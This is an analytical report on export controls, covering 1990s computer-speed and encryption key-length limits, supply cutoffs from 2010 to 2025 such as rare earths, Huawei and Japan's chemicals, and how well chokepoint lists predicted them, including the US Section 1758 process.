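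The August 2000 limit of 28,000 MTOPS is a good test, because GAO recorded what was on the market. The fastest mass-market processor ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. Taking 3,500, k is 8 and the limit should have lasted until early 2005. Measured against desktop computers, it would have, since they still ran at no more than about 12,000 MTOPS in 2004. But the government replaced the limit after less than five months because manufacturers were about to sell servers that combined several processors. The result depends heavily on which product counts as mainstream.

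| What buyers could get | Speed (MTOPS) | k for a limit of 28,000 | Life at d = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest mass-market processor, August 2000 | 3,500 | 8 | 54 months |
| Eight-processor machine due in early 2001 | 26,000 | 1.08 | 2 months |
| Largest known cluster of ordinary parts | 70,000 | 0.4 | −24 months |

The negative number means clusters would have passed the limit two years before the government set it. The real outcome was closest to the middle row, although Clinton was also about to leave office and had come to favour ending the controls. He kept them because the 1997 law required it.

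The limit of 190,000 shows that a limit can stay in force much longer than it is useful. The Bush administration reportedly chose it to let through a popular server that had 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors and was rated at exactly 190,000. With k equal to 1, the formula gives the limit a useful life of zero, but it stayed in force for over four years.

The 2006 measure counted only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more, and it gave vector processors, the kind in traditional supercomputers, three times the weight of ordinary ones. Compared with equal weights, this weighting tripled k for machines with ordinary processors, which adds a little over two years at d = 18.

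A government can also tie the limit to the market. An appendix to the 1991 National Academies study had already called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and suggested indexing them. An indexed limit keeps k constant and never expires. But the computing power needed for a given military problem does not rise with the market, and better algorithms tend to reduce it. An indexed limit therefore keeps rivals a fixed distance behind, but as it rises, it allows exports of computers powerful enough for more and more military uses.

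### What the limits achieved

Defenders of the limits could point out that large machines with tightly connected processors stayed scarce outside the United States and its allies. In 1995 at least 250 installations worldwide were above the controllable floor. Clusters replaced these large machines least well, and some of the work the large machines suited was sensitive. A 1998 Energy Department study, which GAO summarised, found that fast computers could help China's nuclear programme more than any other, particularly if a treaty banned test explosions. India and Pakistan could make better use of them after their May 1998 tests, which gave them data for simulations. A country building its first simple weapon needed only personal computers.

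The limits also made exports easier to track. Because exporters had to keep records and report sales above 2,000 MTOPS, GAO could count 77 such machines that went to China and 19 that went to India without individual licences between January 1996 and September 1997. American officials traced one Sun Microsystems computer to a military research institute in Changsha, which had bought it through a Hong Kong distributor, and the machine went back to the United States in November 1997. In 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to illegal exports after its computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. Both sales would have been harder to challenge without a limit.

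The same incidents also support the other side, since both machines arrived. China allowed no inspections after delivery until 1998, and about 700 were overdue in January 2002. An inspector could confirm that a computer was in the right building, but finding out what people ran on it would have required specialists and intrusive searches. The 1996 rules also required exporters to tell civilian buyers from military ones, which was hard in China, where state companies often had ties to the army. The US government dropped the distinction in 2000.

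Restrictions could also encourage rivals. In 1986 India's weather service got a Cray supercomputer under safeguards that kept other Indian scientists from using it. Indian engineers later built the Param series of supercomputers from Western processors and installed more than 30 of the machines, some in Canada, France and Germany. GAO's figures suggest that Param remained far behind American machines, so the setback to the policy was modest.

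The commercial cost was probably small by the end. China bought only about 3 percent of American exports of computers and components in 2004, and licence applications for computer sales there came to $35 million. Nobody measured the benefit. The government never established which countries could use faster computers for which weapons, so neither supporters nor critics of the controls could say how many months a limit had delayed any weapons work. The 1998 sequel to the Stanford study, CISAC's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, judged the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past", which seems about right for 1998. After 2000, when clusters ran at more than twice the limit, the stronger argument for keeping the rules was that they let Washington see where the big machines were going.

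### Encryption and the length of the key

Over the same years the United States controlled encryption software by the length of its keys. A key is a string of bits, and someone without it can try every possible key. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. The government wanted foreigners to have only encryption that its own agencies could break, but as computers became faster, others could break it too.

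In the early 1990s the State Department treated strong encryption as a munition and in practice let companies freely export products with keys of up to 40 bits. In 1996 the Clinton administration moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the administration eased the rules for banks and for products with "key recovery", which lets the authorities obtain a spare copy of the key. In 1998 it relaxed controls on 56-bit products generally and backed away from key recovery.

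By then both limits were too low to protect anyone against a serious attacker. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, linked about 250 workstations and found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. At that rate a 56-bit key would have taken roughly 26 years. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine it had built for less than $250,000. A similar machine could have found a 40-bit key in about three seconds. Foreign customers had good reason to reject American products with such keys, and a 1999 George Washington University survey listed 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

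Strong American encryption also reached other countries. PGP, a free program for encrypting email, spread abroad over the internet soon after its release in 1991. In 1997 the company that had formed around PGP found a legal way to export the code, as one of its managers recalls. Hoffman (2020), in *The History of Code is Free Speech*, describes how the company and its lawyers printed the complete source code as a book, reasoning that the government could not ban its sale. They used a typeface designed for scanners, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and released a working program.

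The rules were hard to defend because they allowed people to export code on paper but not the same code on a disk. Three Americans, Daniel Bernstein, Philip Karn and Peter Junger, challenged them in court. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein, holding that source code can be speech and that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint (Schneier, *The 1999 Crypto Year-in-Review*, 1999). The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before a final decision.

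In September 1999 the administration announced that companies could export encryption with keys of any length to most buyers after a technical review, except in countries it accused of supporting terrorism. The regulations followed in January 2000, after companies and privacy groups objected to the first draft. Publishers of open-source encryption could put their code online if they told the government where to find it. In October 2000 Commerce eased the rules further for 23 countries, including the members of the European Union (Congressional Research Service 2001).

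The computer limits had failed gradually because each buyer needed their own machine, and every sale that a licence officer blocked left one fewer abroad. Encryption software, like AI model weights, could be copied for free, so one leaked copy was enough to supply everyone who wanted it, and no threshold could restore control after that.

The controls did affect people who never went looking for strong encryption. Netscape and Microsoft gave foreign users weaker versions of their web browsers, and most people keep whatever their browser comes with. For several years this probably made much ordinary foreign traffic easier for American intelligence to read, while anyone with a reason to hide could download PGP. In 2015, after the policy had ended, security researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the short export keys of the 1990s.

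## Dependencies exposed by supply cutoffs, 2010 to 2025

The speed and key-length limits applied to whole groups of countries, but the best-known cutoffs since 2010 have each had one main target, usually during a dispute. These cutoffs show which supplies cause harm when a state withholds them. For each, we can ask whether a government had named the supply beforehand, how much of it the supplier controlled, and how long the target took to replace it.

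### Japan's rare earths in 2010

On 7 September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with two Japanese coastguard vessels near the Senkaku islands, which Japan administers and China claims. Japan arrested the captain. China responded by stopping exports of rare earths to Japan, according to the World Economic Forum's *How Japan solved its rare earth minerals dependency issue* (2023). Rare earths are 17 metals, some of them essential to the strong magnets in electric motors. China produced 97 percent of the world's supply at the time.

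It is not certain that China imposed an embargo on Japan. China had already cut its worldwide rare earth export quota by 40 percent, to just over 30,000 tons, and exporters had nearly used it up, according to Ifri's *Spat in the East China Sea Offers Lesson on Raw Material Dependence* (2010). Shipments to Japan might have stopped even without an embargo, and Beijing denied targeting Japan. Buyers were still alarmed, and prices of some rare earths rose by 500 percent or more over the next year, Seaman (2019) reports. Japan, the United States and the European Union won a complaint at the World Trade Organization, but the ruling took four years, according to FPRI's *China's monopoly on rare earth elements and why we should care* (2020).

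In 2007 Japan began a research programme to reduce the use of dysprosium, a rare earth in magnets, along with indium and tungsten. In June 2010, three months before the collision, an expert group working for the European Commission put rare earths on a list of 14 critical raw materials, so they count as a correct pick. But Japan's national stockpile held seven metals, none of them rare earths, and Quartz's *Japan's rare earths strategy has lessons for US, Europe* quotes an industry official who says that Jogmec, the state minerals agency, turned to rare earths only after the crisis.

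Analysts disagree about why the damage was limited. Eugene Gholz argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Rare Earth Elements and National Security* (2014) that market forces, not policy, had quickly corrected the vulnerability. High prices led to new mines and caused manufacturers to use less of the materials. He concluded that even a near-monopoly may give a state power only briefly.

What happened to the new mines weakens that argument. Molycorp, which reopened an American mine with private money, went bankrupt in 2015 after prices collapsed. The Australian company Lynas, which sent its first large shipments to Japan in 2012, also nearly failed, but Jogmec and the trading house Sojitz rescued it. Solís and Tagami report in *What lessons can be learned from Japan's critical minerals strategy?* that China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from 85 percent in 2009 to 58 percent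 in 2020. It was back to about 70 percent by 2024, according to a Wall Street Journal article on Magzter.

Clayton and colleagues' formula, with a σ of 2, implies that a complete Chinese cutoff would raise costs to 6.7 times normal at a Chinese share of 85 percent, 2.4 times at 58 percent and 3.3 times at 70 percent. Fifteen years of effort roughly halved the estimated cost. These figures understate Japan's dependence on China for the heavier metals because they average all rare earths together. Lynas did not separate dysprosium until 2025, so Japan still depended almost entirely on China for those metals.

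### ZTE, Huawei and the foreign direct product rule

In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, from buying American goods for seven years. ZTE had admitted to illegal sales to Iran and North Korea, and had then misled officials about disciplining the staff responsible. American suppliers provided an estimated 25 to 30 percent of the components in its equipment, and ZTE stopped its main operations within a month of the ban. If other suppliers' components had been interchangeable with the American ones, losing 30 percent of supply would have raised costs by only about 40 percent.

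The formula fails here because it applies to competing versions of the same input. A phone needs a processor, a radio chip and an operating system, and more of one cannot replace another. American companies supplied a modest share of ZTE's parts but nearly all of a few essential ones. ZTE had no time to adapt. President Trump intervened, and in July the Commerce Department lifted the ban in return for a $1 billion penalty, another $400 million in escrow and new management.

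American officials did not need a list of chokepoints to cut off a named buyer, because such a ban covers everything that American rules reach. The buyer soon finds out which part matters most, even if the officials don't know.

Huawei, a much larger Chinese company, was harder to cut off. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, so suppliers needed a licence to sell it any item under American jurisdiction. Google stopped providing its apps and services for new Huawei phones. But the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC kept making processors to Huawei's designs, because controlled American content made up less than 25 percent of the processors' value.

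Washington closed this gap with the foreign direct product rule. The rule dated from 1959 and gave the United States jurisdiction over some foreign goods made directly from American technology, but it had been narrow. In 2020 Commerce wrote a version for Huawei. A company in Taiwan with a chip to sell would apply it like this:

1. The company checks whether ordinary American jurisdiction covers the chip, because it is American-made, passes through the United States or contains enough controlled American parts. If not, it goes on to the next step.
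2. It looks at how it made the chip. The rule covers a chip that comes directly from certain American software or technology, such as chip-design programs. It also covers a chip from a factory whose essential equipment is itself a product of American technology, even if someone built that equipment abroad.
3. It looks at who will receive the chip. The rule applies if the company knows that Huawei or a listed affiliate is a party to the sale, or that the chip will go into something Huawei makes or buys.
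4. If the answers to steps 2 and 3 are both yes, the company needs an American licence, although the seller, the buyer and the chip are all foreign.

The first version of the rule, in May 2020, covered only chips made to Huawei's own designs, so Huawei could still buy finished chips from another designer, such as MediaTek of Taiwan. In August Commerce dropped that condition, and TSMC's shipments to Huawei ended in mid-September.

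The rule gets its power from American tools, which every advanced chip factory relied on. American companies supply 90 percent of rapid thermal processing machines, which several steps of chipmaking require, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*. A factory that defied the rule risked fines and the loss of spare parts and service. In 2023 the American company Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei more than seven million hard drives that it had made abroad.

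The rule also reduces the old problem of foreign availability. *Export controls work differently when trading partners act together* (Nordqvist, 2026) summarises a National Bureau of Economic Research paper estimating that coordinated controls cut a target's imports substantially more than American controls alone. The rule lets Washington impose some of that coordination without its allies' consent. But it also gives every foreign manufacturer a reason to want tools with no American technology in them.

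Huawei stockpiled chips during the sixteen months between the Entity List and the end of TSMC's shipments. Its revenue still fell by about 29 percent in 2021, and it sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand. In August 2023, three years after the cutoff, it released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker. *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026) cites an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that a later SMIC processor, the Kirin 9030 Pro of late 2025, performed like a three-year-old flagship Android phone five years after the cutoff.

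### Three chemicals for South Korea in 2019

In July 2019, during a dispute over South Korean court rulings on wartime forced labour, Japan tightened export licensing for three materials used by South Korean chip and display makers: polyimide film for flexible screens; photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that transfers a circuit pattern to a chip; and hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans chips. In the first five months of 2019, Japan supplied 94 percent of South Korea's imported polyimide film, 92 percent of its imported photoresist and 44 percent of its imported hydrogen fluoride.

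Japan ended a bulk licence that had let exporters ship the three materials freely to South Korea. It did not ban the exports, but it required a separate application for each contract, which could take 90 days. All three materials were already on international control lists, so they count as hits under the rules used here, though they were listed for reasons unrelated to South Korea. Hydrogen fluoride, for instance, was listed because it can be used to make nerve agents. In August 2019, a month after Japan's change, South Korea's government published its own list of 100 materials, parts and machines to secure.

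South Korean factories kept running, but how far they replaced Japanese supplies varied by chemical. Domestic companies could already make hydrogen fluoride and needed only to purify it further and win customers' approval, which they did within months. Japan's share of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports fell from about 42 percent in 2018 to 8 percent in 2022. Its share of photoresist imports fell only from 93 to 77 percent, because photoresist recipes took decades to refine. When Japan removed the restrictions in March 2023, its hydrogen fluoride producers had permanently lost much of their business in South Korea.

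### China's minerals, 2023 to 2025

China's licensing of gallium in August 2023 also covered germanium, a metal used in fibre optics and infrared lenses. China refined about 60 percent of the world's germanium, far less than its share of gallium, and Canada and Belgium also had producers. China extended licensing to graphite in December 2023 and antimony in September 2024, then added tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium in February 2025.

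China's rare-earth controls of 4 April 2025 did the most harm. Two days after President Trump announced steep tariffs, China required licences for seven of the heavier rare earths and for magnets that contain them. China has over 90 percent of the world's capacity to refine rare earths, Asia Times reports. By May, too soon for any manufacturer to have built a refinery, Ford had closed a factory in Chicago for a week and Suzuki had halted production of its Swift.

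Washington retaliated by restricting exports of chip-design software and aircraft engines to China, then lifted those restrictions in early July 2025 as part of a deal on rare earths. This is the clearest case on record of one chokepoint offsetting another. In October Beijing went further and, copying American export rules, claimed jurisdiction over foreign goods in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the value, and over some goods made with Chinese rare-earth technology. It suspended the measure a month later.

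This time the US government tried to avoid a repeat of Molycorp's bankruptcy. The Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, which now owns Molycorp's old mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years to protect it from cheap Chinese supply.

### Lists built from production figures

Governments had warned of nearly all these mineral restrictions years in advance. The European expert group of 2010 started with 41 raw materials and rated each for its importance to European industry and for supply risk, which it calculated as

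supply risk = σ × (1 − ρ) × Σ (sᵢ² × gᵢ)

Here σ is how hard the material is to replace (not the σ in Clayton and colleagues' formula), ρ is the share of demand that recycling meets, sᵢ is country i's share of world output, and gᵢ is a score that is higher for countries with worse governance. Squaring the shares gives concentration heavy weight. Before the other adjustments, one country with 97 percent of output contributes 0.94, while five countries with 20 percent each contribute 0.2 in total.

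This formula covers two of the three parts of the definition of a chokepoint, suppliers and substitutes, but omits the years a buyer needs to replace a source. The eight criteria that the White House used in 1995 covered none of the three.

The list also allows a better test than any technology list, because the group published all 41 candidates. It rated 14 of them critical, so f, the fraction of the field it covered, was 34 percent. By the end of 2025 China had restricted exports of nine of the 41, and seven of those nine (rare earths, gallium, germanium, graphite, antimony, tungsten and indium) were on the list. The group had left off the other two, tellurium and molybdenum. China also restricted bismuth, which the group had not considered. The list therefore caught 78 percent of the restricted candidates, 44 points better than chance. A random draw of 14 candidates would include at least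 seven of the nine about four times in a thousand.

The real odds are less impressive, because China restricted all nine and the formula favoured materials that it dominated. Counting a licence requirement as leverage is also generous. In December 2024 China openly banned sales to the United States of only three of the nine, gallium, germanium and antimony, all of which were on the list. Of the seven listed materials that China has not restricted, cobalt came closest to a cutoff. The Democratic Republic of Congo suspended cobalt exports in February 2025, but its aim was to raise the price.

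Later lists are longer, so correctly naming a mineral that is later cut off is less informative. The American list of critical minerals grew from 35 entries in 2018 to 50 in 2022 and 60 in 2025, partly because the Geological Survey began listing rare earths individually. Correctly listing a mineral also does not secure its supply. Germany's only producer of primary gallium closed in 2016, six years after the European group had named the metal. When China announced its export controls in 2023, the Pentagon had a stockpile of germanium but none of gallium.

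### China's list of 35 technologies

China's best-known list came from *Science and Technology Daily*, the science ministry's newspaper. Between April and July 2018 it ran 35 articles, each about one technology that China had to import. The series began just after the ZTE ban, and one headline read "ZTE's Chip Problem, China's Worry". The reporters drew on academics, industry insiders and other experts, according to *The semi-secret list of techs* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In 2020 the education ministry posted a summary, which CSET translated as *35 Key "Stranglehold" Technologies* (2021).

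The entries are far more specific than anything on the American lists of the 1990s. The summary alone names the foreign suppliers for twelve of them. Canon Tokki of Japan held the high-end market for the vacuum machines that make OLED screens, and sold a handful to a dozen a year. The American company Velodyne had over 80 percent of the market for LiDAR, the laser sensors on self-driving cars. Three companies took 70 percent of world revenue from chip-design software. Imports met at least 90 percent of demand for high-pressure hydraulic pumps. Other entries covered bearing steel, diesel fuel injection, underwater connectors and the microscopic spheres that separate a screen's two glass sheets.

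Reporters did not work through trade statistics and used import figures only where experts had them. A purely statistical list would have been longer and less useful. Caixin Global's *China's US import dependence is narrowing unevenly* (2026) counts 158 categories of goods in which China is still more than 30 percent dependent on the US. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2, losing a supplier with a 30 percent share raises costs by a factor of only 1.4, so most of these categories are unlikely to be chokepoints, and the few that are would be hard to pick out.

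In the articles, CSET also found reasons for the dependence that have little to do with science. Chinese companies, including state-owned ones, often bought foreign components because they doubted the quality of domestic ones, and discoveries in Chinese universities frequently never reached the market. Cutting off items like these can help the target country, because its own suppliers gain customers.

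Four entries clearly anticipated supply cutoffs, all in 2019. The Netherlands let the export licence for an advanced lithography machine lapse, and Huawei lost Google's version of the Android operating system, its American radio chips and its suppliers of chip-design software. The entry on "chips" came too late to anticipate ZTE's cutoff and is otherwise too broad to score.

The list also left out machines for depositing thin films, heating wafers and implanting ions, although American controls concentrated on such tools early on. It included aircraft engine housings but not the engines themselves, which Washington withheld for a few weeks in 2025. Most of the other 30 entries have so far been false alarms, and a few were almost bound to be, such as iCLIP, a laboratory method for finding where proteins bind to RNA, and Western safety certification of aircraft.

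### How many of the 35 China has solved

The introduction to Zhang (2025), *China's self-sufficiency in 35 critical "stranglehold" technologies*, says China has broken foreign monopolies in 60 to 70 percent of the areas. The Chinese article it translates claims only "meaningful breakthroughs or partial progress" for that share. The article lists LiDAR, heavy gas turbines, aircraft steel, OLED machines and touch sensors as fully or almost fully replaced by domestic products, and electron microscopes, chip polishing and the most advanced lithography as still foreign-dominated. It is also imprecise. It rates aircraft engines, which the 2018 series did not cover, and it says domestic products have replaced imports in more than 21 areas, which on its own would be over 60 percent of the 35.

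Two papers in a Chinese engineering journal give cautious assessments of China's progress. In *Evaluation of Breakthrough Development Effectiveness in Ten Key Areas*, Wang, You and colleagues (2026) assessed 16 industries covered by the Made in China 2025 plan and judged five world-leading, two at an advanced world level, eight somewhat behind and one far behind. In *Review and Prospect of the Development of China's New-Generation Information Technology Industry*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026) still describe high-end chips, core software and key equipment as chokepoints to overcome.

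Independent assessments agree with the cautious Chinese ones. The article Zhang translated says the Shanghai company SMEE has delivered a lithography machine for 28-nanometre chips. California Insider's *China faces critical chokepoint in advanced chipmaking tools, think tank says* reports that researchers at CSET found almost no Chinese gain in the overall lithography market. China's share was only 4 percent even in i-line machines, an old type used for simple chips. TrendForce's *Breakthroughs Still Needed in Critical Equipment* (2025) reports progress in four other kinds of chipmaking equipment but says lithography and ion implantation are still bottlenecks. Even a "breakthrough" can earn little. China Daily reports that one of the first Chinese makers of an advanced type of photoresist earned a little over 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, from it in 2024.

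Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* offers the best explanation of the pattern. Chinese companies gained most in industries that needed heavy capital, had a large and often state-supported home market, or were too new to have an established leader. LiDAR, where the Chinese company Hesai now leads and Velodyne merged with a rival in 2023, fits the last two conditions. Batteries fit all three. The 2018 series covered China's reliance on imported battery separators, but in July 2025 Beijing restricted exports of its own battery-making technology, which CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) describes as a sign of confidence. Lithography, electron microscopes and photoresist fit the conditions poorly because a few established foreign companies have decades of know-how.

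### Lists by dependent states and lists by leading ones

| List | Basis | Entries | Specific entries that a state later restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 1995 | The leader's research goals | 27 areas | DRAM, on a generous reading |
| European expert group, 2010 | A dependent region's production and supply figures | 14 | 7 |
| Science and Technology Daily, 2018 | Experts in a dependent country on what it had to import | 35 | 4 |

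The dependent parties did better at picking chokepoints because a buyer knows what it cannot get elsewhere and often knows the supplier's name. A technological leader has to forecast which technologies will matter, and its researchers have little reason to think about refineries or bearing steel.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the White House. Its list had to look decades ahead, while the four Chinese hits came within about two years, when Washington was already pressing Chinese companies. Dependent parties have biases too. Bromley and colleagues warn that companies seeking subsidies exaggerate how critical their products are, and a Chinese laboratory hoping for a grant had a strong incentive to tell a reporter that its field was in a stranglehold. Some apparent false alarms may also be successes, if public alarm about LiDAR or separators helped win funding for the replacements.

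Lists made by dependent parties also go out of date when the dependence reverses. Entry 24 on the 2018 list was the main bearing of tunnel boring machines, a part that Chinese manufacturers bought from Germany and Sweden. By November 2026 most of the world's tunnel boring machines came from factories in China, and Beijing was likely to gain control over their export from December, according to The Business Times' *China's message to its rivals* (2026). India uses the machines to dig tunnels that would carry troops to its disputed border with China.

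China is now listing technologies in which it leads. In April 2020 Xi Jinping called for making global supply chains more dependent on China (Nakano, 2021). In March 2026 a team from Chinese research institutes proposed 63 technologies whose export the country might restrict, according to The Star's *China team drafts 'comprehensive' sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026). The team considered whether foreign alternatives exist, but it found many of its candidates by analysing patents, which show who is inventing but not who is buying. The 63 include electromagnetic aircraft catapults, space robots and "lifelike robots", but few foreign factories would stop without them.

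## The 2018 export control law and the new general lists

In the summer of 2018, as *Science and Technology Daily* finished its series on what China had to import, Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act. The August law ended the Pentagon's list and, in Section 1758, created a process to identify technologies that the United States should stop selling freely.

The section, now part of the U.S. Code, sets out these steps:

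1. The Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, with other agencies, identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and that existing control lists do not already cover. They use public and secret information and outside advisers, and the public can comment.
2. The agencies consider how far other countries have developed each technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether a control would limit its spread abroad.
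3. Commerce imposes a control. At a minimum, exporters need a licence for countries under an American embargo, including an arms embargo, which covers China.
4. The State Department proposes the technology to the relevant group of exporting states, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. If the group has not added it after three years, American officials decide whether to keep the control on their own.

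The 2018 law improves on the 1979 definition because it has officials consider how far other countries have come, which at least addresses foreign availability. But Congress did not tell them to count suppliers, look for substitutes or estimate how long a buyer would need to replace a source, so a technology with ten American makers could qualify as easily as one with a single maker.

The word "emerging" also led officials to focus on technologies still in the laboratory, while most of the supplies that states have withheld since 2010 were mature products such as refined metals and photoresist. The word "foundational" could have covered those products, but Congress defined neither word.

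Legislators had considered letting the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies, also review American companies' joint ventures abroad. They dropped the idea in exchange for a promise that BIS would identify and control the important technologies itself. Michael McCaul, then the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, described this bargain in a 2022 statement, *McCaul on BIS Decision to Change Terminology, Dodge Statutory Responsibility*.

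### The notice of November 2018

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began with a 2018 notice, *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, that asked for public comment on 14 categories: biotechnology, AI, navigation and timing, microprocessors, advanced computing, data analytics, quantum technology, logistics, 3D printing, robotics, brain-computer interfaces, hypersonics, advanced materials and surveillance. Most came with examples, about 45 in all, including machine translation, deepfakes and molecular robots.

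The categories showed where BIS would search and had no legal force. BIS asked how to define an emerging technology, where to find candidates, how far other countries had come, and how controls would affect American leadership. It did not ask companies which of their products foreign customers could not get elsewhere. The notice also left out anything already on the control list, such as lithography machines. BIS promised a separate notice on foundational technologies.

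Two of the notice's examples look far-sighted now. It listed "AI chipsets", the last of eleven entries under AI, almost four years before the US restricted such chips in October 2022. It also listed "stacked memory on chip", which closely describes the high-bandwidth memory that the US restricted in December 2024. Both would count as hits if the notice had been a control list, but it gave them no more emphasis than smart dust or functional textiles, and BIS did not follow up on either through this process.

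### The 2021 commission report and the change of terms

By 2021 BIS still had no finished list. Rafaelof (2021) concluded in *Unfinished Business* that the Commerce Department had "failed to carry out its responsibilities". The paper was written by staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, and the commissioners did not necessarily endorse it.

BIS received 246 comments on its 2018 notice. It renamed an existing advisory committee and assigned it to identify technologies five to ten years ahead, but the commerce secretary's 19 appointees did not meet until May 2020. They had met three times by June 2021. The law recommended meeting at least every 120 days, which would have meant about eight meetings by then. In August 2020, BIS published a notice on foundational technologies that did not name any. The notice drew 54 comments, and BIS published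 nothing more.

The delay also affected investment screening, because some foreign investors must notify CFIUS before buying into an American company that works on a listed technology. Rafaelof cites an estimate that foreign investors put just over $17 billion into American AI start-ups in 2019 and 2020. Clear definitions would probably have required some of them to notify CFIUS. CFIUS could still act without a list, as it did in May 2020 when it stopped Ekso Bionics, a Californian maker of robotic exoskeletons, from forming a joint venture with Chinese investors.

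In May 2022 BIS stopped distinguishing "emerging" from "foundational" technologies and began calling both "Section 1758 technologies". It announced the change in a proposed rule on four marine toxins, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Department Plan to Nix “Emerging” and “Foundational” Technologies Distinction*. BIS considered a technology emerging if it was still in development and foundational if it improved on something already in production. The toxins fitted both descriptions because they occur in nature but only new methods make them easy to isolate and purify. BIS argued that sorting technologies into the two groups had sometimes delayed controls.

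The argument is reasonable for toxins, but McCaul feared that the change would let BIS avoid the harder half of its task. BIS had identified no foundational technologies in four years. The change also did not noticeably speed up new controls. The toxin rule took eight months, and the control on automated peptide synthesizers, machines that build short protein chains, took 27. BIS first asked for comments on the synthesizers in September 2022, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Proposes Designating Automated Peptide Synthesizers as a Section 1758 Technology*, and the control followed in December 2024.

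### What the search produced

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes the results on its *Emerging Technology Division* web page. The page has 46 entries that BIS agreed with other states and one that the United States imposed alone. Of the 46 agreed entries, 31 came through the Australia Group, whose members coordinate controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, and 15 came through the Wassenaar Arrangement.

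| Subject | Entries | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 31 | 24 precursor chemicals, 4 toxins, cultivation chambers, software for making DNA, peptide synthesizers |
| Chipmaking | 5 | EUV mask software, wafer polishing, two kinds of wafer material, chip-design software |
| Space, aircraft and undersea | 4 | Launch vehicles and spacecraft, suborbital craft, an engine technology, underwater microphones |
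| Encryption and surveillance | 3 | Encryption to resist quantum computers, phone-cracking tools, police monitoring software |
| Other electronics and machine tools | 3 | Microwave transistors, software for recovery from electrical pulses, a rule on combined machine tools |

Precursors and toxins make up 61 percent of the 46 entries. BIS added 37 entries before it changed its terminology in 2022 and nine afterwards, the most recent in December 2024.

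Much of the Section 1758 register consists of controls that BIS would probably have adopted anyway, so it overstates what the law achieved. The first five entries, added in May 2019, implemented decisions that Wassenaar's members had made in December 2018, less than four months after the law passed and before BIS had finished collecting comments on its notice. Rafaelof found that the 2020 additions on chemicals and cultivation chambers had no direct connection with the 14 categories and came out of talks already under way in the Australia Group.

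The five chipmaking entries are precise enough to score. In October 2020 BIS listed software for computational lithography with EUV light. A lithography machine projects a pattern from a mask onto a wafer. The image blurs at very small sizes, so engineers use this software to distort the mask's pattern in advance to make it print correctly. The same day, BIS listed the know-how for polishing 300-millimetre silicon wafers to within 20 nanometres of flat over an area of 26 by 8 millimetres. In August 2022 it added software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors. In these transistors, the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side, which reduces leakage at the smallest sizes.

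EUV lithography and chip-design software had already given states leverage in 2019, so these two entries count as late listings, although they closed real gaps. There is no sign yet that the polishing entry has given anyone leverage, but it is too early to call it a false alarm.

The two remaining chipmaking entries, also from August 2022, cover gallium oxide and diamond substrates, the wafers on which companies build chips for very high voltages. China later restricted raw gallium and superhard materials, which include synthetic diamond. As with the Pentagon's 1989 entry, the supplier of the raw material had the leverage.

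No entry covers AI chips. The entry closest to AI is the register's one unilateral control, which covered software for training neural networks to analyse satellite images and similar data. BIS imposed it in January 2020 and renewed it twice. The United States asked Wassenaar to adopt the control, failed to get consensus, and let it expire in January 2023. It never gave anyone leverage and counts as a false alarm.

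### Why AI chips are absent

The need for multilateral consensus explains much of the register. Wassenaar has 42 members, including Russia, and any one of them can block an addition. According to *House Committee Chairman Issues Report on Problems and Recommendations*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, McCaul concluded in a review he published as the committee's chairman that the arrangement could not meaningfully control transfers to China. The Australia Group's members mostly agree about nerve agents, which makes its task easier and helps explain why it supplied two-thirds of the entries.

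But consensus cannot be the whole explanation, because Section 1758 let Commerce impose interim controls while the talks went on, and BIS used that power only for the satellite software.

Companies that answered the 2018 notice had reason to resist controls on their own products, and the law told officials to consider possible harm to American development. McCaul's staff added that BIS sits in a department whose purpose is to increase exports, according to WTTL's *McCaul Report Calls for Export Control Reform*. Yet Rafaelof notes that some respondents in 2018 recommended end-use controls on certain high-end AI chips, as a national commission on AI also did in March 2021. Some researchers preferred to control chipmaking equipment, because AI chips had wider commercial uses. Both proposals later became American policy, so BIS had received the right ideas but lacked a way to pick them out of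 246 submissions.

It would have helped if officials had ranked candidates by the number of suppliers and the time needed to replace them. AI chips and several kinds of chipmaking equipment would have come near the top, and most of the 14 categories would have had no supplier to rank. BIS now says its Emerging Technology Division uses intelligence and trade data to assess supply chains and foreign availability. That is a better approach, but the register has had no new entry since December 2024, so it doesn't show what these assessments have led to.

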